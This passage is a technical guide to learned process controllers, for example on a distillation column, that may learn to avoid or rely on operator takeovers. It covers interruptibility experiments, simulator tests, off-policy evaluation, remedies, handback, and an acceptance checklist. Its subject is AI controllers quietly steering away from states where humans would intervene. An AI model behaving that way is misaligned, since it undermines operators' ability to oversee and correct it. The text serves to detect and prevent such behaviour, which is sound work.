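The test can show either avoidance of takeovers or reliance on them. Leike and colleagues hold that an agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. A twin that spends more time above 2.0 bar after training with takeovers may have learned to rely on them.

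### The cart-pole experiment

An early experiment of this kind shows how easily a twin comparison can mislead. Möhn's 2017 paper *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* reports on learners that balance a pole on a moving cart. At each step, the learner pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 point if the pole is still up. Both versions of the task had the same physics, but in the interrupted version the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre.

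Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ) with and without interruptions. Sarsa(λ) is a form of Sarsa that spreads each update over recently visited states. Each of the four combinations had 156 training rounds, all started from scratch. Each round had 200 episodes of at most 500 steps.

The first analysis found that both learners avoided interruption. Sarsa(λ) spent four to six times as many steps left of the centre with interruptions as without, and Q-learning spent two to three times as many. Möhn later withdrew the conclusion for two reasons.

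According to an online comment by Möhn, under the name rmoehn, Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the original measure could make even a learner unaffected by interruptions look biased. The measure counted all steps within 1.0 units of the centre. An uninterrupted cart could cross that boundary and come back, and its later steps counted too, whereas an interrupted cart's episode ended at the crossing. Suppose that both carts spend 100 steps on the left and 60 on the right before crossing, and that the uninterrupted one then returns for another 40 steps on the right. The uninterrupted cart has spent 50 percent of its counted time on the right and the interrupted cart 38 percent, although both followed the same policy. Patrick LaVictoire suggested that Möhn stop counting at the first crossing in both versions.

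The other reason was that the runs gave inconsistent results. Möhn's notebook lists the results of five runs as logarithms of the ratio of time on the right to time on the left. The table shows them as the share of counted time spent on the right.

| Run | Sarsa(λ), uninterrupted | Sarsa(λ), interrupted | Q-learning, uninterrupted | Q-learning, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 12% | 53% | 25% |
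| 2 | 60% | 19% | 47% | 31% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 51% | 48% |
| 4 | 30% | 54% | 32% | 62% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% | 62% | 38% |

Taken alone, the second run would suggest that interruptions drive both learners to the left, while the fourth suggests the opposite. On average, interruptions reduced the time on the right by 6 percentage points for Sarsa(λ) and 8 for Q-learning, but the standard errors are about 15 and 10 points. The settings may also have changed between runs. Even without interruptions, Sarsa(λ) spent from 13 to 63 percent of its time on the right, which means that much of the variation had other causes.

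Part of it may have come from how the original program broke ties. When two actions had equal estimated values, it always chose the same one, which made the cart's movements lopsided. In the revised edition, reported in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn broke ties at random, added discounting, used ten times as much data and ignored everything after the first crossing. The table gives the cart's average position, with negative numbers left of centre.

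| Learner | Uninterrupted, mean (standard deviation) | Interrupted, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 (0.450) | −0.116 (0.374) |
| Q-learning | −0.074 (0.485) | −0.160 (0.394) |

Both interrupted learners kept the cart slightly further left, by 0.06 and 0.09 units on a track that extends 2.4 units each way. Möhn drew no conclusion from this and reported having "more questions than answers". For example, the distribution of cart positions under Q-learning stayed stable for six million steps and then began to change again.

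The revised data contain some 25 million steps, but steps within a training round depend on each other, and only the rounds are independent. Treating the steps as independent would make even a tiny difference look certain. Möhn doesn't report how much the average position varied between rounds. If its standard deviation was 0.3, the shift of 0.06 for Sarsa(λ) would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. A twin comparison should therefore treat each complete training run as one observation. The lander experiments typically used only five to ten runs per setting, and their results were noisy. For example, landers trained only to avoid interventions succeeded more often when the supervisor stopped them 12 steps late (44 percent) than 8 steps late (27 percent).

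The average position is also a poor measure of avoidance. The interrupted carts covered a narrower range, as their smaller standard deviations show, and this can shift the average without any general preference for the left. Time spent close to the boundary, or the number of times the cart crosses it, would measure avoidance more directly. For the column, this means measuring time above 2.0 bar instead of average pressure. It is best to choose the measure before seeing any results.

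An engineer can test the baseline by training two groups of controllers without takeovers and comparing them. If the groups differ by as much as the twins do, the difference between the twins is weak evidence of takeover avoidance. Möhn's notes also include a suggestion to add a conventional controller that doesn't learn as an independent baseline.

Even a clear result would have had little bearing on the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because Möhn's interruptions ended the episode, which can make even Q-learning avoid them. The proof covers interruptions that temporarily impose another policy, and Möhn listed those as an idea for further research.

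### Moving the takeover threshold

Comparing twins shows whether takeovers change the controller's behaviour, but not how closely that behaviour follows the operators' threshold. To measure this, the engineer trains several controllers in the simulator, each with takeovers at a different pressure, while the column still floods at 2.4 bar. In a second series, the engineer keeps the takeover pressure fixed and varies the pressure at which the column floods. The table shows the highest pressure that each of two ideal types of controller would allow with a margin of 0.05 bar.

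| Takeovers start at | Column floods at | Controller that avoids takeovers | Controller that avoids flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 bar | 2.4 bar | 1.95 bar | 2.35 bar |
| 2.2 bar | 2.4 bar | 2.15 bar | 2.35 bar |
| 2.2 bar | 2.6 bar | 2.15 bar | 2.55 bar |

The result can be expressed as a slope:

$$s = \frac{\text{change in the controller's highest pressure}}{\text{change in the takeover threshold}}$$

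A slope of 1 means that the controller fully follows where the operators step in, 0 means that it ignores this, and 0.5 would mean partial avoidance. As with the twins, the engineer measures the highest pressure the controller reaches with takeovers switched off. A controller that relies on takeovers would then go past 2.4 bar and flood the column.

This design is less sensitive to poor baselines than a single pair of twins, because a controller that is cautious for an unrelated reason, such as product purity, stays cautious wherever the threshold is set. It also needs few runs if the effect is strong. With ten controllers at each of two thresholds 0.2 bar apart, and a standard deviation of 0.05 bar between controllers, the standard error of the slope is about 0.11.

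Langlois and Everitt's results predict the slope for some algorithms. Q-learning's slope should be 0 after enough training on executed actions, and Sarsa's should be positive if takeovers reduce reward. Including Sarsa as a control checks that the test can detect avoidance, since learners of this kind avoid interruptions both in theory and in the Off-Switch experiment.

The simulated operators must sometimes fail to step in. If they always take over at 2.0 bar, the column never floods during training, and a learner that ignores takeovers can't learn that 2.4 bar is dangerous. Randomly omitting one takeover in five solves this problem and is safe in a simulator.

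No one appears to have published this test for a process controller, but Pronovost and colleagues ran a similar one on the simulated lander. Without changing the physics, they changed which descent speeds triggered an emergency stop, so that these overlapped partly, and then fully, with the speeds at which an expert policy lands safely. Landers trained with their RIFT method learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the expert or the policy they had started from. They had adapted to the supervisor's stop threshold rather than the physical limit, as one would expect from a reward that penalised every stop.

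Both simulator tests examine a training method, so only someone who can retrain the controller can run them. A plant that buys a finished controller can run it in a simulator without takeovers and see whether it stops near 1.95 or 2.35 bar. This is weaker evidence, because many things could make a controller stop at 1.95 bar. If the supplier trains on plant logs, the engineer can also ask the supplier for two versions trained on simulated logs with different takeover thresholds.

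### Estimating performance from logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new controller would perform from data that other controllers and operators produced. It is tempting because it needs neither a simulator nor the plant. A standard method, importance weighting, counts each logged shift more heavily if the new controller would have been more likely to act that way:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(u_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t})}{\beta(u_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t})}\right) G_i$$

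Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $G_i$ is the yield of shift $i$. In the earlier example, suppose the new controller always holds its course in an aggressive shift. If operators took over in 95 percent of 200 such shifts, the estimate depends on the 10 shifts in which the old controller held its course, each with a weight of 20. If operators always took over, holding has zero probability under $\beta$ and no logged shift matches the new controller's behaviour.

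More data of the same kind can't solve this problem. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves, in a general setting, that if a policy never takes an action in some situation, two different effects of that action can fit the policy's data equally well. Choosing between them requires either an assumption that links the missing case to observed ones or new data that include the action. Trimming the poorly covered states from the evaluation is a common remedy, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that it changes the question, which doesn't help if the missing states are the ones of interest. An engineer who trims the states where operators always took over gets a good estimate only for the remaining states.

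*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that the correct answer in such cases is a range. In the shift example with takeovers in 40 percent of aggressive shifts, the log shows that holding yielded 110 in the other 60 percent. Suppose that holding in the shifts with takeovers would have yielded at least 20 (a flooded column) and at most 110. The value of an aggressive start without operators is then between

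$$0.6 \times 110 + 0.4 \times 20 = 74 \quad \text{and} \quad 110$$

A cautious shift yields 100, so the log doesn't show which is better. The engineer still needs to find out whether holding would have yielded more than 85 on average in the shifts where operators stepped in.

A physical model can narrow the range. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) develops this approach for medical treatment, where some kinds of patient almost never stop a drug early. It uses data for histories in which the strategy occurs often enough, and a mechanistic model for the rest. Lowering the cut-off reduces reliance on the model but makes the estimate depend more on a few heavily weighted records. For a column, the estimate would use logged shifts for pressures at which operators sometimes left the controller alone, and a heat and mass balance, which can't be checked against the log, for the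 others.

Off-policy evaluation also serves a different purpose from the simulator tests. It estimates the controller's yield, and even a perfect estimate would not explain why the controller stays below 2.0 bar.

### Comparing behaviour on the live plant

A live comparison avoids simulator errors, but it is slow because the relevant events are rare. Suppose that the column enters a takeover-prone state in 10 percent of shifts under one controller, and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 6 percent under another. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of shifts needed for each controller is

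$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.06 \times 0.94\bigr]}{(0.10-0.06)^2} \approx 720$$

At three shifts a day, each controller needs 240 days of testing. A single column that alternates between the two controllers needs 480 days, but two identical columns running side by side could finish in 240.

| Fall in the share of shifts | Shifts per controller | Days on one alternating column |
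|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 2,140 |
| From 10% to 6% | 720 | 480 |
| From 10% to 2% | 134 | 90 |

These figures are for independent shifts. If the controllers alternate daily and any two shifts on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, the figures rise by a factor of $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$, and detecting the fall from 10 to 6 percent takes about 770 days.

Each cooling trial lasted three months, which would be just long enough to detect the largest fall in the table. Three months was enough for Luo and colleagues because they measured energy use every hour. Even so, they didn't compare different versions of their controller, because each version would have had to run long enough to cover a range of weather and loads.

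A continuous measure, such as the highest pressure in each shift, can also shorten a test for avoidance. If that pressure has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, an engineer needs 63 independent shifts per controller to detect a 0.1 bar fall in the average, which takes 42 days on one column.

Luo and colleagues also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. A plant can group hours by weather, feed composition and customer demand in the same way. It should not group them by pressure or anything else the controller influences, because comparing only hours at the same pressure would hide the avoidance that the test is meant to detect.

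If a new controller spends less time above 2.0 bar than the old one in a live test, it may be avoiding takeovers or it may just control pressure better. Running the twin controllers from the simulator on the plant is more informative, because they differ only in whether their training included takeovers. Asking operators to tolerate higher pressure during the test would reveal nothing about a controller that has stopped learning, because its behaviour no longer depends on when they step in.

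The engineer should record more than the time in takeover-prone states, because a controller can pass on one measure while performing badly on others. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* reports that a supervisory controller in a simulated chemical plant could avoid nearly every automatic trip while violating many constraints, intervening in two thirds of normal disturbances and losing product.

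### The evidence from industry

No thesis, supplier paper, conference paper or journal article appears to have measured takeover avoidance in an industrial process controller. Published accounts of the best-documented deployments don't include the numbers needed to calculate it.

Control Global reports that the ENEOS column ran for 840 hours without a takeover, but doesn't break those hours down by plant state. Luo and colleagues explain how people could switch off their cooling controller, but not how often anyone did or under what conditions. Rawat notes that even the evidence for energy savings in commercial cooling comes from those two field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

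Other industrial work has been done only in simulation. *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Stolte and colleagues, describes a proof of concept at Shell for a group of catalytic reactors with 52 adjustable settings. The controller trained on a physical model of the reactors, without operators, and lost reward for violating constraints. A study like this would be well suited to adding simulated takeovers and training twin controllers.

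The absence of measurements doesn't show that the effect is rare. Amazu and colleagues note that little research has examined whether logged interventions could indicate safety and control performance.

A plant could fill much of this gap by publishing the number of takeovers and automatic hours in each plant state, before and after it introduced a learned controller. In the invented log above, operators took over 52 times in 1,400 automatic hours. Suppose two new controllers each reduce the number of takeovers to 18.

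| | High pressure: hours | High pressure: takeovers | Normal pressure: hours | Normal pressure: takeovers | Total takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 200 | 40 | 1,200 | 12 | 52 |
| New controller A | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 12 | 18 |
| New controller B | 20 | 4 | 1,380 | 14 | 18 |

Takeovers fell by 65 percent with both controllers, but for different reasons. Controller A runs at high pressure as often as before, and operators now let it keep control there. Controller B has nearly stopped running at high pressure, where operators still take over at the old rate of 0.20 per hour. Production and trip figures for each state would help show whether B was avoiding a real hazard.

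The report should also explain how the training data treated takeovers and how the company chose between versions of the controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, recommends keeping separate records of the periods before, during and after each human takeover, and recording its trigger, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. It also warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase. Confidentiality need not prevent publication. Singh and colleagues rescaled their data to protect Shell's process, and a plant could do the same with its pressures and production figures while still reporting meaningful takeover rates.

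## Choosing a remedy and accepting a controller for service

If tests show that a controller avoids takeovers or relies on them, the right remedy depends on which part of its training caused the behavior. Several parts may be responsible, since the same log can record the wrong action and also end an episode at every takeover.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The log pairs the controller's proposal with the result of the operator's action | Store both actions and train on the executed one | Old logs are hard to repair |
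| Each takeover ends an episode | Estimate the value of the state beyond the takeover | The estimate may rest on harmless visits only |
| The update uses the operator's next action | Use the controller's own next action instead | The learner also ignores real losses of control that the log labels as takeovers |
| Operators always took over in a state | Fill in the missing experience from a simulator | Someone has to build the simulator and check it |
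| The reward penalises takeovers | Put a price on the hazard itself | Someone has to estimate the hazard |
| The controller keeps learning from takeovers in service | Freeze the policy before deployment | The controller can't adapt to wear or new feed |

There appears to be no published plant trial of any of these remedies. Proofs or simulations support training on executed actions, estimating value beyond a takeover, and using the controller's own next action. Support for the other remedies is inferred from how learners and plants behave.

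### What the remedies cost

It makes sense to store both actions first, because they take up little space and an engineer needs them to check everything else. With five-minute steps, each proposed output adds about 105,000 values a year to the historian. The engineer should turn off compression for these tags. If someone kept the previous controller's settings, it may be possible to reconstruct its proposals for older logs by running it again on the recorded measurements. The reconstruction becomes less reliable the longer an operator had been in charge.

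Estimating value beyond a takeover and using the controller's own next action require only small changes to the training code. Neither remedy helps in states where operators always took over. Labelling errors can also do harm. If the log records a sticking valve as a takeover, the controller will plan as if the valve worked.

A simulator can supply the missing experience, and it may not need to be very accurate. In the shift example, the choice depended only on whether holding course would have yielded more than 85 units in the shifts with takeovers. If the simulator predicts 110, it can overestimate by up to 25 units without changing the decision. Manual operation can partly check the simulator, because it shows how the column responds to operators' moves at high pressure, but not how it would respond to moves that no operator would make.

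One remedy is to penalize the controller for flooding, off-specification product or equipment damage, but not for the takeover itself. Suppose a flood costs 3,000 units in lost production and repairs, and high pressure earns 5 units an hour more than normal pressure. The extra earnings reach 3,000 units after 600 hours, so the controller should avoid high pressure if the column would flood more than once in that time without operator takeovers. At 0.20 takeovers an hour, operators would take over 120 times in 600 hours. The controller should therefore avoid high pressure if more than one in 120 takeovers prevented a flood.

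The invented log contains only 40 takeovers at high pressure. Even if engineers reviewed them all and concluded that none had prevented a flood, the true share that do could still be as high as 7 percent, far above one in 120. The log is too small to set the price by itself, so the price has to come mainly from a heat and mass balance or from past incidents.

The engineer should also set the penalty as if operators will never step in. If operators prevent 98 percent of floods and the calculation credits the controller with this, running at high pressure looks worthwhile until about 42 percent of takeovers are real rescues. The controller would then rely on takeovers even though its reward has no term for them.

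Freezing the policy prevents takeovers in service from changing what the controller has learned. It works best if the controller was trained without takeovers, for example in a simulator. A frozen policy gradually becomes outdated as heat exchangers foul and feeds change, so someone will eventually retrain it. Takeovers can then influence the controller again, through the new training data or the choice between versions, but this influence is occasional rather than continuous, and people can inspect it.

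### A controller that operators keep overruling

The main objection to these remedies is that they may work too well, since a controller that ignores takeovers will keep entering states where operators overrule it. In the invented log, operators take over after about five hours at high pressure and stay in charge for five hours. A controller that always returned to high pressure would face about 2.4 takeovers a day and spend half its time under manual control.

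It would also have a lower average yield than a more cautious controller. In the shift example, takeovers in 90 percent of aggressive shifts would cut their average yield to 83, compared with 100 for a cautious shift. This happens because the controller chooses the actions that would be best if operators never intervened.

Operators are unlikely to accept this for long. They can switch the controller off or clamp its limits until it hardly moves anything, as Desborough and Miller found operators had done with many predictive controllers. The plant then loses the controller's benefit in every state, including those where nobody objected to it. Sometimes the operators will be right, because they have heard that a fan is failing or can smell solvent.

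This is a strong objection to a controller that ignores takeovers and has no other source of the operators' knowledge. But engineers can add that knowledge without penalising the controller for being interrupted. They can review the takeovers with operators, for example every month, and write down what each one revealed. If the column was about to flood, they may add a hard limit on pressure or a larger penalty for flooding. If an analyser was drifting, someone should repair it and leave the controller unchanged. If the operators can't give a physical reason for a takeover, they might agree to a supervised trial at higher pressure.

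In the earlier record, 35 of the 40 takeovers at high pressure happened during the 50 hours when the condenser fan was failing. Lowering the pressure limit only during those hours would avoid nearly all of these takeovers and give up 250 units of production. Keeping the column out of high pressure for all 200 hours would avoid five more takeovers but give up 1,000 units. The narrower limit requires someone to enter the fan's condition into the control system, which is a small job compared with retraining the controller.

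Hard limits suit conditions that the plant must never reach. A condition that is acceptable for a while, such as slightly impure product, can be given a penalty instead. The hard limits belong in the control system outside the learned policy, so that retraining can't change them. Each should have a written reason, a responsible person and a review date. Otherwise, a team could set a limit at the pressure where operators usually step in, which would recreate takeover avoidance by hand. Even then, a later engineer could find and question the written limit more easily than the same caution inside a neural network.

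Some of what operators know cannot be expressed as a limit or a price. A controller that ignores takeovers can still work well if such cases are rare, because the operator takes over, deals with the problem and hands back control. If takeovers remain frequent in one state after several reviews, the controller probably lacks an important measurement, or the operators and engineers disagree about the hazard. A temporary limit is reasonable until they find out which.

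### After the operator hands back control

Freezing a policy doesn't fully protect it from takeovers if it has a memory of recent measurements, because during a takeover those measurements reflect the operator's decisions. Conrad and colleagues found that simulated drones collided more often after regaining control. Their study provides the most detailed evidence on handback that bears on process controllers.

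Each drone had to cross a square 20 metres wide while avoiding up to ten moving aircraft. It received noisy, delayed positions for the three nearest aircraft and could see its destination for only five of every 45 steps. The drone needed memory to do this, as a policy without memory reached the destination in only about 10 percent of runs, even with three other aircraft.

The researchers ran each situation twice with the same starting positions and random seed, once without interruption and once with a supervisor steering for 10 or 20 steps. They left out pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, so a supervisor's poor steering would not count against the policy. With the standard network, the interrupted drone later collided in about 15 percent of pairs in which the uninterrupted one did not.

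An override changes both the drone's position and its memory, so Conrad and colleagues also tested the effect of memory alone. They copied the memory from an interrupted run into a drone that had flown without interruption, leaving its position unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6 percent. The copied memory changed the drone's commands, which changed what it observed next, and this sustained the disturbance.

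The obvious fix of resetting the memory at handback increased collisions because it also erased useful information about the surrounding traffic. Freezing or hiding the measurements during the override did not reliably help either.

Giving the policy information about the override, through the last proposal and the flag described earlier, did help. The researchers tested three ways to use this information. One network processed it separately from the measurements and then combined both in a single memory. Another kept two memories. A third, gated network used the override information to adjust the measurements before they entered the memory. Collisions after handback fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and performance without interruptions did not get worse.

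The benefit was less consistent when the supervisor reacted to danger, as plant operators often do. In one test, the supervisor stepped in whenever another aircraft came within 2 metres. Among the pairs in which the uninterrupted drone succeeded, the network with two memories failed in about 47 percent, hardly better than the standard network, and the network with a single combined memory failed in about 24 percent. In a small trial with one human operator, the redesigned networks reduced such failures from about 65 percent to between 21 and 25 percent.

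Some of this probably applies to slow processes. The 20-step override lasted two seconds, but a two-hour takeover of a column with five-minute steps lasts 24 steps, so the controller's memory takes in a similar number of unfamiliar observations. The length of each takeover may matter more than the total length. A single 20-step override caused failures in 48 percent of pairs, while four five-step overrides caused them in 30 percent. Resetting the memory could be a mistake in a plant, since a controller that uses the past day's measurements would need another day to rebuild them.

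Other parts may not apply. A drone can collide within seconds of handback, whereas a column usually drifts long enough for an operator to step in again. Conrad and colleagues expect no such problem in controllers that can calculate each command from the current state, which include most regulatory loops. A PID loop does have a small memory, its accumulated error, but control systems commonly adjust it at handback to prevent a jump. A learned controller with good measurements may need little more than that.

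The slower pace also allows a more careful handback. During the last part of a takeover, the controller can run in the background, receiving the measurements and the operator's commands while its proposals have no effect. The operator hands back control once the proposals are close to the current settings, and the control system restricts large moves for the first hour. An engineer can test this in a simulator by running the same disturbance with and without a takeover, as the drone researchers did.

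An engineer might give the override flag to the policy but withhold it from the value estimate, so that the estimate doesn't learn a separate, lower value for manual operation. Conrad and colleagues gave the flag to both, so their results don't show whether this would work. If the policy is trained in a simulator and then frozen, the engineer can also make sure that simulated takeovers don't reduce the reward.

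### Keeping manual mode and the trip system independent

A takeover has to work even if the learned controller has failed, so the manual switch must act between the controller and the valves. The controller should have no permission to change operating modes, alarm limits or trip settings. If it stops sending valid commands, the conventional loops should take over with safe setpoints. An engineer can test all of this by unplugging the controller's computer and then making the controller send absurd values.

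The trip system needs even stricter separation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts a process plant with a machine that has a simple off switch. Halting a plant abruptly can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control, so the plant has to shut down in a set order. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves them towards their safe state. A learned controller that could delay or reorder these steps would weaken the protection against its own mistakes.

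Putting protection in software creates a further risk. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Although this was a deliberate attack, it is also a good reason to keep a learned controller off the computers and networks that run the trip system.

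People must also be able to run the plant without the controller. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from a discussion of cyberattacks, which can disable far more than one controller, but it suggests that the usual fallback should be well-tuned conventional automation, with full manual control for shorter periods.

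Independence guarantees that a takeover succeeds once an operator decides on one, but the controller can still keep the plant out of the states where an operator would want to take over. This problem remains in the earlier examples of the sticking reflux valve and the nearly full buffer tank, even though the manual switch works perfectly.

Someone also has to recognise that a stop is needed. Perez cites the 2014 release of toxic gas at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, which killed four workers. Alarms had indicated high pressure, but the staff attributed it to a familiar condensate problem. Operators whose controller has kept the plant away from difficult states for years will have had less practice reading such signs.

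One remedy is to run the plant deliberately in the states the controller avoids. Every few months, with extra staff present, operators could raise the column to 2.1 bar or open the reflux valve fully, and practise taking over and handing back control. These exercises reduce production somewhat and require a safety review beforehand, but they test equipment that the controller no longer uses and provide recent data on those states. The log should mark them as planned so that nobody later counts them as takeovers.

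### Current guidance

The most specific official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in six other countries. The guidance is voluntary and covers the computers that run physical equipment. It advises plants to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI, and to define performance and safety thresholds for switching back. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

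Several of CISA's recommendations would also help to detect takeover avoidance, although the agency wrote them mainly with safety and security in mind. It advises plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. This log would show whether the controller or an operator issued each command. CISA also recommends contracts that require suppliers to explain their AI features and let the operator disable them. A plant could use the same contract to ask how the supplier treats takeovers in training.

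CISA recommends testing the controller first on dedicated test systems, then in realistic setups with real hardware, and only then in production. It warns that people may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The guidance mostly covers whether people can take control, not what the controller learns when they do, so a plant could follow all of this advice and still have a controller that avoids takeovers.

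International guidance on AI agents, which act through software tools with limited supervision, now includes interruptibility as a separate principle. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any time, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. The response should be proportionate to the problem, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. Plants already have most of these options, since an operator can narrow a limit, put one loop in manual or switch off the whole controller. Reversal is harder, because restoring a setpoint doesn't recover feed that has already become off-specification product.

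Laws cover who may stop a plant in more detail than they cover stopping AI. Perez notes that US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An acceptance plan for a learned controller should likewise name who can switch it off and state that they don't need its developers' permission.

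AI legislation is less complete. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. For frontier AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends verifying containment before an agent resumes. A plant has to write its own conditions for handback, such as a repaired instrument, stable measurements and agreement from the operator on shift.

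### Acceptance checklist

A plant can put a learned controller into service with reasonable confidence if the engineer responsible can confirm the following points.

1. The historian stores the proposed and executed actions without heavy compression, along with the source of each command and the controller version.
2. The supplier has explained how training treats takeovers, including where episodes end, which next action the update uses, whether the reward contains a penalty and how the team chose between versions.
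3. In a simulator, moving the pressure at which operators take over has little effect on the controller's highest pressure, while moving the flooding pressure changes it as expected.
4. With simulated operators switched off, the controller stays clear of the real hazards.
5. Every hard limit and hazard price has a physical reason, a responsible person and a review date.
6. Manual mode, the conventional loops and the trip system all work when the controller is disconnected or sends invalid commands.
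7. Handback works after both short and long takeovers, and operators have practised it.
8. The plant has a baseline of takeovers, automatic hours, production and trips for each important plant state.

The plant may still accept a controller that fails the simulator test in point 3 if it considers slightly lower production acceptable, and if operators know which states the controller avoids and visit them regularly for practice. It should not accept a controller that fails point 4 or 6 until someone fixes the problem.

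### Signs that should trigger a review

Once the controller is in service, the engineer can compare each month with the baseline. The clearest warning of takeover avoidance is that takeovers become less frequent and the plant also spends less time in the operating conditions where they used to happen. Someone should then find out why, even if production looks normal.

| Sign | What to check first |
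|---|---|
| Takeovers and time in takeover-prone states both fall | Whether the controller is avoiding takeovers |
| Takeovers keep recurring in one state | Whether a measurement, limit or hazard price is missing |
| Operators narrow the controller's limits | What worries them, and whether uptime figures hide it |
| Operators take over again within an hour of handback | The controller's memory and the handback procedure |
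| Trips or near misses rise when the control room is busy | Whether the controller relies on rescues |
| Production falls without a change in feed or demand | Whether the controller has become too cautious |

Even if the figures look good, the engineer should review the controller after events such as a major change of crew, any retraining or retuning, or a repair to an instrument that used to cause takeovers. After such a repair, the engineer should check that the controller starts using the states that the fault had made troublesome. If it doesn't, the old takeovers may still be influencing it through the training data, or someone may have forgotten to remove a temporary limit.
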